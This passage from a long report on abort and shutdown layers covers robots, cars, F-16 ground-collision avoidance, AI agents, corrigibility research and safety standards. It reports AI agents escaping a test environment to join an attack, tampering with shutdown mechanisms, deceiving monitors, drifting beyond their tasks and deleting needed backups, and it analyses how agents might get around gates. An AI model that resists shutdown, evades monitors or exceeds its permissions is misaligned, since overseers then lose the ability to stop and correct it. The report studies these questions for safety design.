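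The monitor also had to estimate how sharply the path was bending. If it used few points along the path, noise could trigger a false intervention, but many points could hide a sharp bend. The researchers used many points for the real robot, accepting some risk of missed interventions to avoid false ones.

All these faults were in a conventional controller. Only the last three runs, on an outdoor course, used a neural network, which was trained to imitate recordings of a person driving the robot. With the monitor predicting 0.6 seconds ahead, the backups intervened three times, for about a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.41 meters of its path. These figures exclude activations at the start and end of the course, which the researchers attribute to breaks in the path. They report no run without the layer, so the network might have stayed within the limit by itself.

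### The same fault with and without a layer

Bansal and colleagues made that comparison in a driving simulator. They recorded a neural network's driving commands on an empty road, then replayed them with a stationary obstacle present, as if the network had failed to detect it. They tested the network alone, Perception Simplex, and a version of Synergistic Simplex that uses the network's lane data. They ran each design ten times with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with it in the next lane.

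| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex with lane data | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Perception Simplex prevented every collision, but it also made nine needless emergency stops in ten runs of a scene where the obstacle was in the next lane. The unprotected network passed that obstacle safely every time. Adding lane data reduced the needless stops to three, because the car could then respond to a nearby obstacle by easing off the throttle.

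Of the three studies, this one gives the clearest evidence that a layer made a difference, but the conditions favored the layer. The weather was clear, and the researchers assumed working sensors and correct lane detection. The injected fault was the one the layer was designed to catch. Because the car received recorded commands, the ten runs of each scene were nearly repeats of one run, so they provide little evidence of how many other mistakes the layer would catch.

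In a separate simulator, Bansal and colleagues let the safety layer send the obstacle's position to the car's route planner. The car completed 29 of 39 routes despite an obstacle in its lane, because the planner sometimes changed lanes before the layer needed to brake. A layer that can request a new plan may therefore cause fewer stops if the main controller responds early enough.

### The F-16's ground collision system

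Auto GCAS has a far longer record, but it guards a human pilot. Its computer predicts the aircraft's path from satellite positioning and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the system first prompts the pilot to avoid the ground. If the pilot does nothing, it takes over and pulls into a 5 g climb.

The system worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the program based on accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the data and found that they did not account for hours flown. He obtained the flying hours and concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who reacted too late or were incapacitated. The program resumed. By the fall of 2010, testers had flown 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures.

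The Air Force began using the system in late 2014 and had installed it on more than 600 F-16s by 2016. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, puts the totals at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. The totals may differ only because the two organizations counted at different times. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system this spring, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

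Credit for a save can be hard to assign. In one case, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g, and his F-16 fell from over three miles to below 4,400 feet. His instructor called "recover" over the radio with less than four seconds left before impact. The aircraft rolled upright and climbed. At first the instructor could not tell whether the system or the student had done it, and they found out only by watching the cockpit recording. In Lockheed Martin's account of what seems to be the same flight, the student woke during the recovery and pulled harder. Popular Science describes two other saves over Nevada, six months apart, in which the pilots had also passed out.

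#### What a count of saves leaves out

These counts have no denominator, the same weakness Mapes found in the old accident data. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of times an equipped F-16 hit the ground anyway. Even with no such crashes, 12 successes in a row would support a reliability of only about 78 percent with 95 percent confidence, by the method used for the Apollo tests.

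The laboratory says the system can prevent 98 percent of deaths from flying a controllable F-16 into the ground, and that such crashes cause 75 percent of F-16 deaths. If both figures are right, the system could prevent about 74 percent of all F-16 deaths (0.98 × 0.75). The 98 percent figure is an estimate of what the system can do, and confirming it from service alone would take 149 saves in a row, more than ten times as many as either organization has counted.

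Shapiro also gives an Air Force forecast, based on past accident rates, that the system would save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service life. Both organizations already count more than 10 pilots saved, which suggests that the system was needed, perhaps more than expected.

#### Needless recoveries and the pilot's override

Earlier ground collision systems gave so many false warnings that pilots learned to ignore them. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) describes this as the main limitation of the technology. Auto GCAS avoids needless recoveries by waiting until the last moment, which leaves little margin for an error in the predicted path or the map.

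Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots came to trust the system partly because it avoided needless recoveries. The pilots also wanted the aircraft to pull up much as they would have, and their training let them see that it was reliable. The public counts of saves do not include a rate of needless recoveries in service, so people outside the program cannot easily check how well the system has avoided them.

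Pilots insisted on final authority over the aircraft, so early testers let them override the system at any time. A document from NLR, the Dutch aerospace research center, quotes one of the testers, Mark Skoog, as saying that in some recoveries, a 0.3-second override in the wrong direction made the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude. The team concluded that complete override authority would reduce the protection the system provided.

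But designers also count the ability to intervene as part of doing no harm. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) lists it as a requirement, alongside avoiding injury, structural damage and loss of control. Lockheed Martin says the F-16 system still has an override.

Engineers would not have to make this compromise with a neural network, because they could disconnect it from the controls for the whole recovery. But a network with a wrong estimate of the ground's position could dive again as soon as it was reconnected. This is less of a problem with an unconscious pilot, who gives no competing commands and will usually climb away after waking up.

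### Learned pilots without a public record

The closest military equivalent with a learned controller is still in flight testing. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes six modified F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida that run autonomy software on top of unchanged core avionics. A human pilot commands takeoff and can override the software. The project builds on the X-62A, an experimental F-16 in which an AI flew a mock engagement against a human pilot in 2024.

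AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026) reports that the X-62A also used AI to evade a simulated missile this year. Army Recognition adds that the AI flew more than a hundred test points and behaved consistently with its simulations. Neither account gives figures for how often a fixed layer or a pilot had to overrule the AI.

Public data on road vehicles have a similar gap. US regulators have collected reports of crashes involving automated driving since 2021, but these do not include crashes that a safety layer prevented. Nobody seems to have published a service record listing the interventions, misses and false activations of a fixed layer around a learned controller in drones, aircraft or cars.

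### A disabled brake and a shared navigation unit

Protective layers have also failed because operators switched them off. In March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car had come from the factory with automatic emergency braking. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's engineers had disabled this braking whenever their own system was driving, to keep the two systems from interfering with each other. The main remaining safeguard was the person behind the wheel, who was looking at her phone.

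Uber's software also delayed hard braking for one second after detecting a danger, to reduce false alarms. Both choices were understandable responses to needless interventions, but together they left the car with almost no automatic protection in the last seconds before the crash. When a layer is switched off, its probability of failure on demand is 1, regardless of its test results.

A layer can also lose its sensors to the same fault that causes the emergency. On December 11, 2023, an F-16C crashed near Kunsan Air Base in South Korea. Seventh Air Force Public Affairs' *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash* attributes the crash to the failure of a unit that combines satellite and inertial navigation. The pilot lost the primary flight and navigation instruments in bad weather.

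The investigators did not blame Auto GCAS. But it does not act when a supporting system has failed, so a fault like this one would probably disable the automatic recovery when a disoriented pilot most needed it. Apollo's shared gyroscopes had the same weakness.

### How these records compare with Apollo's

The next table applies the method used for Apollo's six flights to the other records. It treats each simulated run, intervention or recovery as an independent trial of the same system, which makes every record look like stronger evidence than it is.

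| Record | Successes without a failure | Reliability supported with 95 percent confidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo escape tests | 6 | 61 percent | Few flights, most with a staged abort signal |
| Robot of Jäger and colleagues, simulated | 4,000 | 99.9 percent | Same equations as the design |
| The same robot, real, predicting 0.75 seconds ahead | 70 | 96 percent | One kind of fault, and a setting that did best of four |
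| Auto GCAS test recoveries | 1,670 | 99.8 percent | Test conditions, not real emergencies |

The simulated robot has the highest figure in the table, but that figure is the least trustworthy because the same prediction time failed on the real machine. The figure's confidence bound applies only to the simulated robot, so seventy real interventions are better evidence, although they covered only a few curves and one small robot. Simulation is still useful for trying thousands of situations with little effort and for finding designs that fail even under ideal conditions.

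Service records, unlike staged trials, cover real emergencies, but they contain few cases. Auto GCAS has saved pilots only about a dozen times in more than a decade, in emergencies that involved real terrain and blackouts, and the public learns mainly about the successes.

Auto GCAS has a stronger record than Apollo's escape system in that it had to detect each danger as well as escape from it, whereas most of the Apollo tests began with a command from the ground or a timer. It has also saved lives in service, which Apollo's system never had to do. But its task was easier to define, because the ground does not move, engineers can map it in advance, and the same roll and climb works almost everywhere. Apollo's system had to detect many kinds of booster failure, some of which gave almost no warning.

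Apollo's tests involved harsher conditions than the trials with neural networks. NASA deliberately made a capsule tumble while its escape motor fired, and one booster broke up in flight. The nearest equivalents in the neural network trials are a push, a thrown box and a doubled speed command. A neural network guided the delivery robot on three reported runs, fewer than the number of Apollo escape tests.

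The F-16s at Eglin could supply some of the missing evidence. Small Wars Journal reports that the project aims to fly six aircraft repeatedly and collect flight-test data on far more unusual cases than one aircraft could. If the Air Force also recorded every override, whether it was needed, and every time the software should have been overruled but was not, it would have the denominator that the count of F-16 saves lacks.

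## Whether the model carries over to language models and AI agents

The layers around robots, cars and fighter aircraft guard against dangers that instruments can measure, such as a shrinking distance to a wall. A language model only produces text, but it becomes an *agent* when a program around it turns some of that text into actions, such as running code, sending messages or paying bills. The danger may then come from what a message means or what a deletion destroys, which makes every part of an abort layer harder to build.

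### Sensing a harmful plan

Apollo's circuits measured thrust and rotation, which change in many kinds of booster failure. Software can similarly count an agent's payments, record which files it opens and log the servers it contacts. But a harmful plan can consist of steps that each look normal.

Sometimes a danger can be detected only by its effects. Perez reports that in the July 2026 incident, Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Like New Shepard's trigger, this kind of detection doesn't require a list of possible causes. But Hugging Face detected a break-in that had already happened, whereas a loss of thrust can come before any harm.

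Apollo's ground controllers caught slow deviations by comparing the rocket's path with the planned one. An AI office assistant rarely has a plan that precise. In one of Perez's scenarios, an assistant drifts beyond its task one reasonable step at a time, so no single step justifies a stop. In a study that Perez cites, a simple monitor flagged about 95 percent of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. If an agent took one step every two seconds, that would leave about seven seconds, enough for an automatic cutoff but hardly enough for a person to read the log. The monitor's value also depends on how often it flags harmless work.

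Deliberate deception is harder to detect, because much of the evidence comes from the system under suspicion, which may mislead a monitor because it is being checked. A Saturn gyroscope could give a wrong reading, but checking it did not cause the error. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it, but according to Perez, researchers consider this a fragile source of evidence that may disappear.

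### Deciding by fixed rules

Fixed rules work for dangerous actions that have a definite form. A program can block every payment above $500 or every deletion in a certain folder without assessing the reason for it. It can't apply a rule against misleading a customer in the same way, because whether a message misleads depends on what the customer already knows.

Even the safety of a deletion can depend on context. He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, describe an agent that has to free disk space on a database system. It finds a backup folder named "active", assumes the backups in it are still being prepared, and deletes the contents, which were the database's only usable restore points. The agent had permission and the command was correctly written, so a rule that checked only permission and syntax would have allowed the deletion.

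He and Yu tested several kinds of checker on invented changes to cloud systems. Fixed policy rules rejected only 2.1 percent of the safe changes but approved 34.7 percent of the unsafe ones. In Apollo's terms, the rules caused few false aborts but missed more than a third of the emergencies. They received only the structured request, not the evidence behind it, so better-informed rules would probably have caught more.

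Such rules are easy to get wrong, though. He and Yu's sample request for deleting old backups includes a fixed condition that at least one backup volume must exist. Deleting every file inside a volume leaves the volume in place, so the condition would still hold after the last backup was gone.

### When the stop comes too late

Cutting an agent's power or access prevents its next action but does not undo earlier ones. In another of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells an investor's holdings faster than the investor can read the confirmations. If it completed two sales a second and a person needed ten seconds to react, 20 more sales would go through. Reversing them would be slow and incomplete.

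An agent's activity may also be spread over several organizations. The model's developer, the company using it and the cloud provider can each stop part of the system, but scheduled tasks and instructions already sent may continue afterwards. In OpenAI's test, stopping one agent would have left the others running. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them joined the attack.

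An agent's messages and payments can harm people anywhere, so checking an action before it takes effect is more valuable than stopping the agent quickly afterward. For example, if a bank holds a large payment for an hour, somebody has that long to cancel it.

### Halting an agent in mid-task

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that "shut down" is hard to define for an agent that has started to construct a building. The agent may endanger people nearby if it immediately stops controlling its heavy machinery, but parts of it must keep running for hours or days if it has to dismantle what it has built.

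An agent might stop partway through a task, for example after taking money from one account but before adding it to another. Databases avoid this by grouping such steps into a transaction, which either finishes completely or changes nothing. Perez notes that many agents now in use lack transactional safeguards or a way to undo their actions.

Stopping an agent also may not restore the services it disrupted. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. Stopping the agent would not restart the plants, and their output would take days to recover.

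A stop can also affect far more users than it was meant to. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on July 1.

False aborts can be destructive too. In one case Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. It did so, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges. The code words in the Soviet launch procedure guarded against that kind of mistake but added delay. An agent's designers could let many people pause it without losing anything, but require strong proof of identity for a command that deletes files or hands over control.

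### An agent that can take its off switch into account

Unlike a booster, a capable agent may work out that a shutdown would leave its task unfinished, and take that into account when it plans. Soares and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it, does not deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves their ability to correct or stop it as it changes. They argue that most goals give an agent a reason to resist being corrected or stopped, because it can usually achieve more by continuing to run.

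They study this with a simple model in which an agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. Its goals should meet five conditions:

- It shuts down if somebody presses the button.
- It has no reason to prevent the press.
- It has no reason to cause the press.
- Any other agents it builds also obey the button.
- It otherwise does its task as well as possible.

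The second and third conditions are difficult to balance. Suppose finishing the task is worth 10 points to the agent. If shutting down on command is worth only 2, the agent gains by preventing people from pressing the shutdown button, but if it is worth 20, the agent gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by behaving very badly.

A method called *utility indifference* removes both incentives by giving the agent, if it is shut down, exactly the utility it would otherwise have expected. But Soares and colleagues show that such an agent would not give up even the smallest amount of utility to make its successors obey the button. If it wrote software for construction machines, for example, it would leave out the stop function to save a moment's work.

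Compensation also gives the agent a reason to press its own button. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, it expects 5 points on average. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected score without a press is 10. Compensation for a press matches that score, so the agent expects 10 points whichever way the coin lands.

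*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that no single reward function can meet all five conditions across a broad class of decision problems. It proposes several rewards ranked in strict order, so that the agent considers its task only after its safety rewards. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) suggests making shutdown the agent's own goal. An agent that escaped control would then switch itself off, so the goal would act as a tripwire for dangerous abilities. But as Soares and colleagues identified, an agent that can't reach the button itself may cause harm to make people press it.

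### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, try to give a robot an incentive to leave its off switch alone. The robot's objective is to do what is best for a human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow or veto it.

Suppose a robot is considering an action worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot instead waits for a human who vetoes the action only when it is bad, and never makes a mistake, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore gains from keeping its off switch, because the human's decision is based on information the robot lacks.

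If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

This exceeds 2 only when *e* is below 0.4. More generally, if the robot believes with probability *p* that the action is good, where *p* is at least one half, waiting is better only when *e* is below 1 − *p*, which means the human must be less likely to make a mistake than the robot.

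| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a faultless human | Waiting is better if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 2 | 6 | 40 percent of the time |
| 90 percent | 8 | 9 | 10 percent of the time |
| 99 percent | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1 percent of the time |

The incentive to wait therefore shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human ever errs, a robot certain of what the human wants has a reason to bypass the off switch. Sometimes this is the right result. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer its passenger an off switch.

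Higher stakes can restore the robot's incentive to wait for the human. If the robot is 99 percent confident that acting will turn out well, but a bad outcome loses 1,000 points instead of 10, acting at once has an expected value of −0.1 points. Waiting is then the best choice even if the human errs almost half the time. This assumes that the robot gives the bad outcome the same score as the human does.

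*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that programming errors in a robot's model of human values can remove the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Soares and colleagues had described a similar problem, in which programmers tell an agent to maximize people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent might study whether opiates or stimulants produce more satisfaction, and still resist any attempt to stop it from drugging people.

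The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and her assistant knows which one the deletion code fits. The four combinations are equally likely.

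| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should refuse on the old system, where running unknown code loses 1 point on average, and agree on the new one, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 7/4. Even a helpful assistant working for a perfectly rational person can therefore do better by sometimes acting without asking her. Garber and colleagues also find that giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less often.

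Other replies deal with human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any pattern of beliefs and mistakes and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects to an earlier formulation in which an irrational human tries to get the worst result. The error rate *e* in the worked example is similarly crude, because people make more mistakes in difficult cases than in easy ones.

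### How much resistance to expect

*ShutdownMod* (2026) notes that, in published tests, some models have tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Perez concludes that instructions and training cannot reliably make a model stop. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the leading test involved no significant harm and that clearer instructions can remove the tampering.

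Thorstad also disputes the theoretical argument. An agent may have several goals, and respect for people's wishes could outweigh its reasons to keep running. A request to stop also changes the situation by suggesting that continuing may be dangerous. Thorstad compares this to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting from the street but drops it when told to. The dog's preference without a command does not predict how it will respond to one.

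This argument about catastrophes shows that a theorem about an agent's general preference for running does not prove that the agent would ignore an urgent warning. But the argument assumes that the agent believes the warning and cares about the people who give it. Thorstad does not expect critics to deny that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations. That is reason enough for an engineer building a shutdown layer not to rely on the agent's cooperation.

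Training an agent not to resist shutdown can also make it less useful, according to Thorstad. One method teaches agents to be neutral between longer and shorter runs. Thorstad describes a game that lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses the button to collect more coins, but a fully neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring.

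### Gates, limits and cutoffs outside the model

The best argument for applying Apollo's method to agents is that a model cannot do anything by itself. As Perez explains, a model asked to send an email only produces a request, and a separate program with access to the account sends the email. That program is conventional software. Its operators can revoke its passwords, close its account or disconnect it, regardless of what the model writes.

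A *permission gate* is a program that checks each requested action against fixed rules before carrying it out. It works best when the agent has few permitted actions, just as only a small set of wires ran between the Saturn rocket and the spacecraft. An engineer can review a list of ten permitted operations much more easily than everything an agent could do with unrestricted access to a computer.

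A gate can guarantee a spending limit. If the payment program blocks any spending above $1,000 a day, the agent cannot spend more than that through the account, however badly it behaves. Like the recoverable-set guarantee for robots, this does not require anyone to understand the neural network. A limit of $100 per payment would be much weaker, because the agent could make 1,000 payments and spend $100,000.

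The guarantee holds only if the program keeps an accurate total of payments. If $100 of the daily limit remains and the program checks two $80 payments at the same moment, it may approve both and exceed the limit by $60. To prevent this, it has to record each payment before checking the next. It should also block payments if it loses its record of the total.

| Control | What it can prevent | What it does not cover |
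|---|---|---|
| Permission gate | Actions outside a fixed list | Harmful use of permitted actions |
| Spending limit | Larger losses through one account | Other accounts, and harm that costs the agent nothing |
| Revoked password | Further access to a service | Messages and payments already sent |
| Power cutoff | All further computing on the affected machines | Copies elsewhere, and harm to people who depend on the system |

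Perez's analysis of 1,213 incidents of AI harm suggests that such controls are often missing. In about 80 percent of the incidents, nobody stopped the system. In those involving physical harm or agents, the missing element was mostly the technical means to stop it. Two language models classified the incidents, so the figures are approximate.

Soares and colleagues reject restraint as a long-term answer, comparing it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to fight the heating coil. They argue that a very capable agent might find a way around limits its designers thought were solid, so designers should build agents that have no incentive to look for one. Perez draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that a stop has to rest on controls the agent cannot alter or get around, because nobody can yet guarantee an agent's motives.

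Both can be right about different agents. The distinction matters because a gate limits an agent only if every route to the outside passes through it. In the July 2026 incident, the agents broke out of OpenAI's test environment, which was itself a boundary outside the models.

People can attack a gate too. In 2017, investigators found malware designed to reprogram the controllers responsible for safely shutting down a Saudi petrochemical plant. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

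### Proposals for infrastructure and network agents

A design by He and Yu combines a fixed gate with checks by other AI models. It is for agents that manage cloud computers, and it gives them no direct power to change anything. An agent submits a request listing the resources, the operations and the conditions that must still hold afterward, along with a signed record of its evidence. Fixed rules then choose two, four or seven AI validators, depending on the risk. The validators can read the relevant data but cannot change the system, and each signs a vote. The gate carries out the request only if the votes meet a set threshold and all the signatures match.

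He and Yu prove that no change can happen without valid votes, provided every change must pass through the gate and nobody has stolen its keys. They do not guarantee that an approved change is safe, because that depends on the validators' judgment. Approval therefore depends on learned components, even though the gate is fixed.

| Checker | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
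| Fixed policy rules | 34.7 percent | 2.1 percent |
| One model reviewing its own proposal | 18.5 percent | 8.7 percent |
| Panel using one kind of model | 21.0 percent | 6.8 percent |
| Panel using different models and roles | 0.3 percent | 3.1 percent |

The panel using one kind of model was no better at rejecting unsafe changes than a single model reviewing its own work. Part of the reason may be that the panel used a smaller model, but copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. This is the common-cause failure that limited Apollo's voting circuits. A panel that mixed models and roles did much better, but it approved 8.4 percent of unsafe changes in a simulation where its members always failed together.

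The 0.3 percent corresponds to about two approvals in 600 trials, with each of 120 unsafe scenarios run five times. He and Yu generated the scenarios from templates, so the test may have missed dangers that occur in real operations. If 100 of every 10,000 proposed changes were unsafe, the mixed panel would reject nearly all 100 along with about 307 safe ones, so about three out of four rejections would be unnecessary.

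An approval can also go out of date. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) considers mobile phone networks in which several AI controllers share the same equipment. One controller might decide to switch off a radio channel to save energy while traffic is low. If another then predicts a surge, the decision is no longer sound, even though neither controller has malfunctioned. The Soyuz accident of 1966 also involved a rule that remained in force after the conditions it was meant for had ended.

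Belter and Głąbowski propose a layer that stores each decision together with the conditions it depends on, and checks whether they still hold. Their review found no existing method that does this for different kinds of controllers sharing a changing network. The layer can accept, modify, delay or reject an action, or reverse a completed one if possible. In the example, it would reduce the channel's power instead of switching the channel off. If some of the conditions behind a decision are unknown, the layer can treat the decision as valid only while the relevant conditions stay the same. The proposal includes an initial architecture and a formal model but no implementation or test results, so it does not yet guarantee anything about a working network.

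The time available limits what either design can check. Some of these network controllers have between 10 milliseconds and one second to act. The panel tested by He and Yu would be too slow for them, since it took a median of 1.45 seconds for low-risk changes and 4.12 seconds for high-risk ones. Fixed rules can usually run much faster, but they missed a third of the unsafe changes.

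## What standards and laws require of a stop function

Engineers who build a stop function into a chemical plant have to show that it will work, keep testing it while the plant runs, and let people outside the design team check the evidence. AI laws in Europe and the United States require much less. The requirements differ on whether the stop function must be separate from the system it stops, whether somebody must test it by triggering a stop, who judges the result, and whether anyone must report false activations.

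### Emergency stops on machines

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the power. The standard does not cover AI agents, so the last column is only an analogy.

| Category | What happens | Rough equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | Revoking all the agent's access immediately |
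| 1 | The machine brakes under power, then the power goes off | Completing or reversing the current transaction, then revoking access |
| 2 | The machine stops but keeps its power | Pausing the agent while its passwords still work |

Under a companion standard, ISO 13850, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Category 2 is excluded because it leaves the machine powered, so a fault in the controls could start it moving again. A pause button that leaves an agent's passwords valid has much the same weakness. The choice between categories 0 and 1 depends on the machine. A heavy saw blade may coast for a minute if its power is cut immediately (category 0) but stop in seconds with powered brakes (category 1).

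ISO 13850 also requires the stop command to override the machine's other functions and to stay in force until somebody resets it by hand. The reset alone must not restart the machine. The button may supplement guards and other protection but not replace them, because the button works only if somebody notices the danger and presses it.

### Reliability bands and proof tests

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety functions, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to process plants such as refineries. Both grade a function by *safety integrity level* (SIL). For a function needed no more than once a year, each level is a range for the function's average probability of failure on demand.

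| Level | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

Engineers seldom establish these figures through trials alone, since even 0.01 would take 299 successes in a row. They calculate the figures from the failure rates of the parts and the time between *proof tests*, in which technicians trigger the function and check that it works.

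Suppose a shutdown valve can stick without anybody noticing, and this happens at a rate *λ* of 0.02 per year. At a time *t* after a successful test, the chance that the valve has stuck is 1 − e^(−*λt*), or roughly *λt* when that is small. It rises from zero just after one test to about *λT* just before the next, where *T* is the time between tests. The average is therefore

*λT*/2 = 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.01

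for a yearly test. The exact figure is 0.0099, which barely falls within SIL 2 and leaves no margin for error in the failure rate. The next table uses the exact formula for other intervals.

| Time between tests | Average probability of failure on demand | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.005 | SIL 2 |
| One year | 0.0099 | Edge of SIL 2 |
| Five years | 0.048 | SIL 1 |
| Twenty years | 0.18 | None |

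The same valve falls outside all the bands if it goes untested for long enough. A partial test also leaves some faults undetected. If the yearly test can reveal only 90 percent of the possible faults, and the rest stay hidden until technicians replace the valve after ten years, the average becomes 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.02 × 10/2, or 0.019, nearly double the original figure. The countdown check that left out the Little Joe II's explosives was a partial test of this kind.

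This arithmetic suits parts that wear out. A programming error is there from the first day, and a test that repeats the same input will miss it every year. IEC 61508 therefore calls for methods of writing and checking software that become stricter at higher levels, rather than setting a failure rate for it. A regular test of a software cutoff around an AI agent would be most useful for finding what has changed since the last test, such as an expired administrator password or a new server that the cutoff doesn't reach.

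A permission gate that checks an agent's actions all day also needs a different measure of reliability. For functions used more than once a year, IEC 61508 sets bands for dangerous failures per hour, starting at one failure per 100,000 hours for the weakest level. The bands in the table better fit a company-wide shutdown, which operators might need once in several years.

IEC 61511 is fairly strict on the four questions. The safety system must be separate enough from the ordinary controls that their failure does not compromise it. Plant owners must carry out proof tests, and assessors independent of the project team review the work. Owners must also specify the highest acceptable rate of false trips as a design limit, but this requirement does not oblige them to publish a count.

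### Guidance on fixed layers around AI

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. A later technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), discusses how engineers might use AI in safety functions. It also describes the arrangement closest to Apollo's, in which a conventional safety function protects people from equipment that an AI system controls.

A fixed layer can limit the harm from a bad controller, but even with full separation, the controller can increase the risk by creating more emergencies. If the valve in the example is tested yearly and needed once in ten years, it fails in an emergency about once in 1,000 years. If a learned controller caused ten emergencies a year, one would usually occur before the next test could reveal a stuck valve, and the valve would fail in an emergency about once in 55 years.

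TR 5469 gives engineers information but sets no requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples, and was still in draft in 2025.

ASTM F3269 is an aviation practice written specifically for runtime assurance. The 2017 edition covered drones, and the 2021 edition extended it to aircraft systems more widely. It uses the Simplex arrangement, with one or more backups, and requires proof mainly for the trusted parts. The practice is voluntary, so it counts toward approval only when an aviation authority accepts it.

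The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) leaves more room for judgment. Under its 2024 guidance on machine learning, applicants decide whether their evidence about the learned component is sufficient. If it is not, they add a layer of protection, such as a monitor that can switch to a conventional backup. In November 2025 the agency proposed more detailed specifications for consultation. The European Union (EU) has since amended its aviation and machinery regulations through the July 2026 regulation that also amends its AI Act, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

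### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. The people who oversee such a system must be able to intervene in it or "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so the provider has some discretion over how far to go.

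This wording covers two of the four parts of an abort layer, the action and the safe state, and other provisions of Article 14 deal with noticing problems. But the article does not specify how quickly the system must halt, how often the button may fail, or whether it must work when the rest of the software has crashed. A button that only sends a request to the program it is meant to stop could arguably satisfy the text. Providers must test high-risk systems before selling them, but the Act sets no proof test for the stop function. For many stand-alone systems, the provider assesses compliance itself. A needless stop must be reported only if it leads to a serious incident, such as a death or a major disruption of infrastructure.

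The duty does not apply yet. It was to start on August 2, 2026, but the amending regulation took effect six days earlier and postponed it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It will now apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, it will apply from August 2, 2028, and the delay will give the EU's standards committee time to explain how providers can comply, according to Data Protection Report (2026). The committee's standards could supply the missing numbers and tests.

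The Act requires less of a stop button than the machinery standards do. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, which may be true of the paperwork.

### What California dropped

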